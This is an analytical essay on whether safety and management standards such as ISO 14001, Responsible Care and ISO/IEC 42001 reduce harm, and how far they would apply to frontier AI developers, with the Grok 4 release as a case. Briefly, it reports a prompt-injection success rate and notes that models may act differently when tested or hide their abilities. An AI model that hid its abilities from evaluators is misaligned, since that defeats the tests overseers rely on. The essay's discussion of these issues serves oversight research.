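Any comparison between companies that follow a standard and companies that don't is subject to *selection effects*, which arise when the companies that join were already different. Suppose certified swimming pools have four injuries per 100,000 visits and uncertified pools have eight. Certification seems to halve injuries. But if the rates before certification were five and nine, both groups improved by one, and the remaining gap may exist only because more careful councils chose to certify their pools. Selection can also make a useful standard look harmful, if the most dangerous pools are the quickest to join because they need good publicity.

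Researchers try to correct for this by matching members with similar non-members, or by comparing changes over time instead of levels. Neither method fully corrects for it. A new manager who cares more about safety may both apply for a certificate and repair the machinery, and researchers cannot tell from the data which of the two prevented injuries.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, used both methods on OHSAS 18001, a worker safety standard. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with federal injury data. Safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, but after correcting for that, they still estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%.

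The results are weaker for a standard that is not about safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not, perhaps because the injuries they avoided were mostly minor. If so, there is less reason to hope that general good management will prevent the rarest and worst harms.

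Findings in the wider literature are less consistent than these studies suggest. In *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017) screened 2,796 papers and reviewed the 94 that were relevant and rigorous enough. They describe the findings as often contradictory, partly because researchers measure success in so many ways. They also think the studies' similar methods tend to produce predictable and optimistic results.

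It is therefore reasonable to believe that a management standard can reduce the harm it addresses, probably by a modest amount. But these studies covered harms that happen often enough to measure, such as emissions and injuries, and none tested whether a standard prevents an event that has never happened.

### Whether they carry over to AI

A factory that adopts a safety standard can count its injuries the following year and change whatever is not working, but an AI developer cannot do this with catastrophes. It can learn from smaller failures, such as a user getting past a filter, though nobody knows how well these predict catastrophes.

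The technology also changes faster than anyone can collect evidence about it. Bengio and colleagues attribute some of the gaps in knowledge about safeguards to the pace of development, which makes safeguards hard to test under realistic conditions. Attackers change their methods too. According to figures developers reported for models released up to July 2025, attackers given ten attempts to slip a model hidden or misleading instructions still succeeded about half the time. Because models and attacks keep changing, a developer has much less reason to rely on last year's test of a filter than a chemical plant has to rely on last year's test of a valve, if the valve and the chemicals are the same.

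A valve behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI model may not. Transluce researchers found that models behaved differently when the apparent identity of the user changed. Most standards assume that a properly conducted test produces sound evidence, but this assumption fails when a model hides its abilities.

These differences affect some practices more than others. Assigning responsibility for a decision, writing down the criteria beforehand and checking that someone fixed a known fault do not depend on accident statistics or on the model's behaviour. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers already commonly use several layers of protection in case one fails, an idea familiar from nuclear engineering. Practices that depend on knowing how often things go wrong transfer badly to AI. The general standards also have no equivalent of the capability thresholds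 that developers invented for themselves.

There is some evidence that management standards remain useful in complicated settings. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified American manufacturers and found that the gains, including those in safety, were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled (a fault in one part quickly affects others). But engineers understand even a very complex factory far better than anyone understands a large AI model, so the finding may not carry over to AI developers.

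### An incident that ordinary controls might have caught

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 makes a good test case. As SaferAI's researchers recorded, the model scored above the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the company released it without a model card and then left the thresholds out of the final version.

The table applies some ordinary controls from ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework to this case.

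| Control | What it would probably have revealed | Could it have stopped the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Set risk criteria and put them into force | The thresholds existed only in a draft | Only if managers had adopted them |
| Compare the assessed risk with the criteria before release | Grok 4 was above the thresholds | Yes, if managers treated them as binding |
| Check that required documents exist | There was no model card | It could have delayed the release until someone wrote one |
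| Carry out an internal audit | Both problems, perhaps months later | No |
| Manage changes to the policy | The thresholds were about to disappear | No, but managers might have had to give a reason |

These controls require few resources and would probably have brought the problem to someone's attention. It is much less certain that they would have changed the outcome. Neither document prevents a company from raising or deleting its own threshold, so xAI's managers could have seen the scores, changed the criteria and released the model while fully conforming to both documents.

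The comparison with the criteria also works here only because Grok 4's hacking ability showed up in the test scores. If the tests had been too easy and the model had scored below the thresholds, the comparison would have shown no problem, although the other controls could still have revealed the missing model card and the disappearing thresholds.

### Whether developers adopt standards in substance

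Researchers call it *symbolic adoption* when a company adopts the outward form of a standard without changing its behaviour. This can happen without dishonesty, as it does at Ellery, the invented developer where an employee reads NIST's publications every spring and nothing changes. Substantive adoption leaves evidence, such as a launch that managers postponed, a test they repeated or a budget they increased because of something in the standard.

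An organisation can be certified to a standard that it has adopted only symbolically. Boiral (2007) studied nine ISO 14001-certified organisations and found a gap between what their managers said about the standard and what people there did.

The best-known study of the problem concerns the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of chemical companies fell sharply. In 1989 their main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all members to join. It contained more than 100 management practices but, like the NIST framework, left companies to choose their own targets. For example, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling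 short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme. It covered pollution from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies with worse records than their peers were more likely to be members. In one analysis, members also cleaned up more slowly than non-members.

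That second finding is somewhat uncertain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that in effect compares each company with itself. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this method had few changes in membership to analyse. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. But neither analysis found any sign that membership sped up improvement.

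Later studies with more years of data make the picture stranger:

- Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that Responsible Care *raised* toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the whole sample, so this would cancel nearly four years of progress.
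- Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that the same programme *reduced* accidents. Their main estimate is 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Another method gave only 0.66 fewer, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point.
- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether accidents fell further after the programme made outside certification compulsory in 2005. They found no statistically significant effect at 1,136 facilities.

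The programme's requirements may partly explain why it made pollution worse but accidents rarer. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that members had to assess potential accidents, write an emergency plan and train their staff, although the programme set no level of safety for them to reach. Companies may also have had more reason to prevent accidents, because an explosion wrecks their own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

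If the second explanation is right, AI developers should adopt standards most sincerely where a failure would hurt them directly. Model theft is one example, since the thief takes the company's most valuable asset. Harm from a weapon that a stranger builds with a model's help, like pollution, falls mainly on other people, at least until someone traces it back to the developer. SaferAI scored developers much higher on protection against theft than on safeguards against misuse, which fits this pattern, though technical difficulty could also explain the gap.

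The average effect of a standard can differ widely from its effect on any one company. If certification reduces injuries by 20% overall, but half of the certified companies changed nothing, then injuries fell by about 40% at the other half, assuming both halves started with the same number of injuries. The average is useful to a buyer choosing among a thousand factories, but a regulator overseeing six AI developers needs to know whether each one changed its practices.

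Government oversight seems to make companies more likely to follow a standard in practice. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, also found that the effect of ISO 14001 depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which had a government regulator behind it. The nuclear industry's own body twice gave that regulator its assessment of a plant, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

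Short and Toffel also found that companies with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through on their promises, so promises are least reliable from the companies that most need to improve. Companies were more likely to follow through if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Lawmakers may therefore get better results from routinely inspecting every company than from offering a standard as a way to escape punishment, which is roughly what the Texas safe harbour does.

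The Gujarat experiment suggests that who pays the inspectors also matters. Regular outside inspection has barely begun for frontier AI, so a developer's claim to be aligned with a standard is, by itself, weak evidence that it has adopted the standard in substance. The evidence is stronger if the developer can point to decisions that the standard changed.

### Whether adoption is worth what it costs

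The main burden of following a standard is staff time rather than money. Potoski and Prakash cite estimates of $25,000 to more than $100,000 for setting up an ISO 14001 system and having it audited at one facility. A leading AI developer could easily pay many times that. The managers they interviewed also complained of paperwork, which is a more relevant concern for AI developers because few people know how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. If a team of ten such people spent one day a week preparing evidence for a certifier, the developer would lose the equivalent of two full-time testers.

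Delay can also increase risk, as when an urgent repair to a filter waits a week for three signatures, although holding back a dangerous model for a week reduces risk. A sensible procedure lets engineers tighten safeguards immediately and record the reasons afterwards, and requires prior approval only for loosening them.

A better argument against relying on standards than their cost is that they change slowly. ISO reviews its standards on a five-year cycle, and a leading developer can release several generations of models in that time. A team that spends its time on a checklist from 2023 may neglect a danger that nobody had thought of then. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which describes King's research, notes that more effective programmes include forums for making new rules. ISO's committees are such a forum, but they work slowly.

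Companies also help write the rules. Multinationals contributed heavily to ISO 14001, and the chemical industry wrote Responsible Care itself. King and Lenox point out that a trade association worried about its industry's reputation can try to improve public perception instead of fixing the underlying problem. The signatories of the White House accord will face the same temptation when they meet to set standards.

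The most serious objection is that a standard could give false reassurance, which could make it worse than no standard. King and Lenox describe an industry code as a potential "smoke screen". Without a code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Once all the companies adopt the same code, the careless ones look like the careful ones and can argue after an accident that they followed accepted practice.

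Some evidence suggests that Responsible Care reassured outsiders. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. That reassurance was premature for pollution, but it may have been partly justified for accidents if Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right that the programme made them less frequent.

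The first argument for following a standard is that a shared vocabulary helps a developer separate test results from decisions about acceptable risk and lets engineers from other industries point out what is missing from the developer's safety framework.

Comparable reporting may be even more useful. American law required every large plant to report its emissions of the same chemicals in the same way, and without those reports King and Lenox could not have shown that Responsible Care members were improving no faster than other firms. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. The same is true of frontier AI at present, because each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. A standard that required developers to report the same few facts, such as how many deployments had an independent review, would let outsiders check whether the rest of the standard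 was working. The existing ISO and NIST documents do not require such reporting, so this is mainly an argument for writing better standards.

Standards can also outlast the people who adopt them. A cautious chief executive may leave, or change their mind when a competitor pulls ahead. A company can rewrite its own framework quickly, and several have weakened theirs. Abandoning a certified management system takes longer and is more visible, because staff have assigned duties, the certifier has audits scheduled, and customers may ask why the certificate is gone. Certification doesn't protect any particular threshold, but it makes it harder for new leaders to stop assessing risks altogether unnoticed.

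Whether adopting a standard lowers risk overall depends largely on what the developer already does. A developer with no written criteria and no record of who approved its last release would almost certainly become safer by following ISO/IEC 42001 in earnest. One that already has both would gain less, and might lose some of its specialists' time. A standard would most clearly increase danger if a regulator accepted the certificate and stopped asking about the models. A government can avoid this by continuing to question certified developers about their models.
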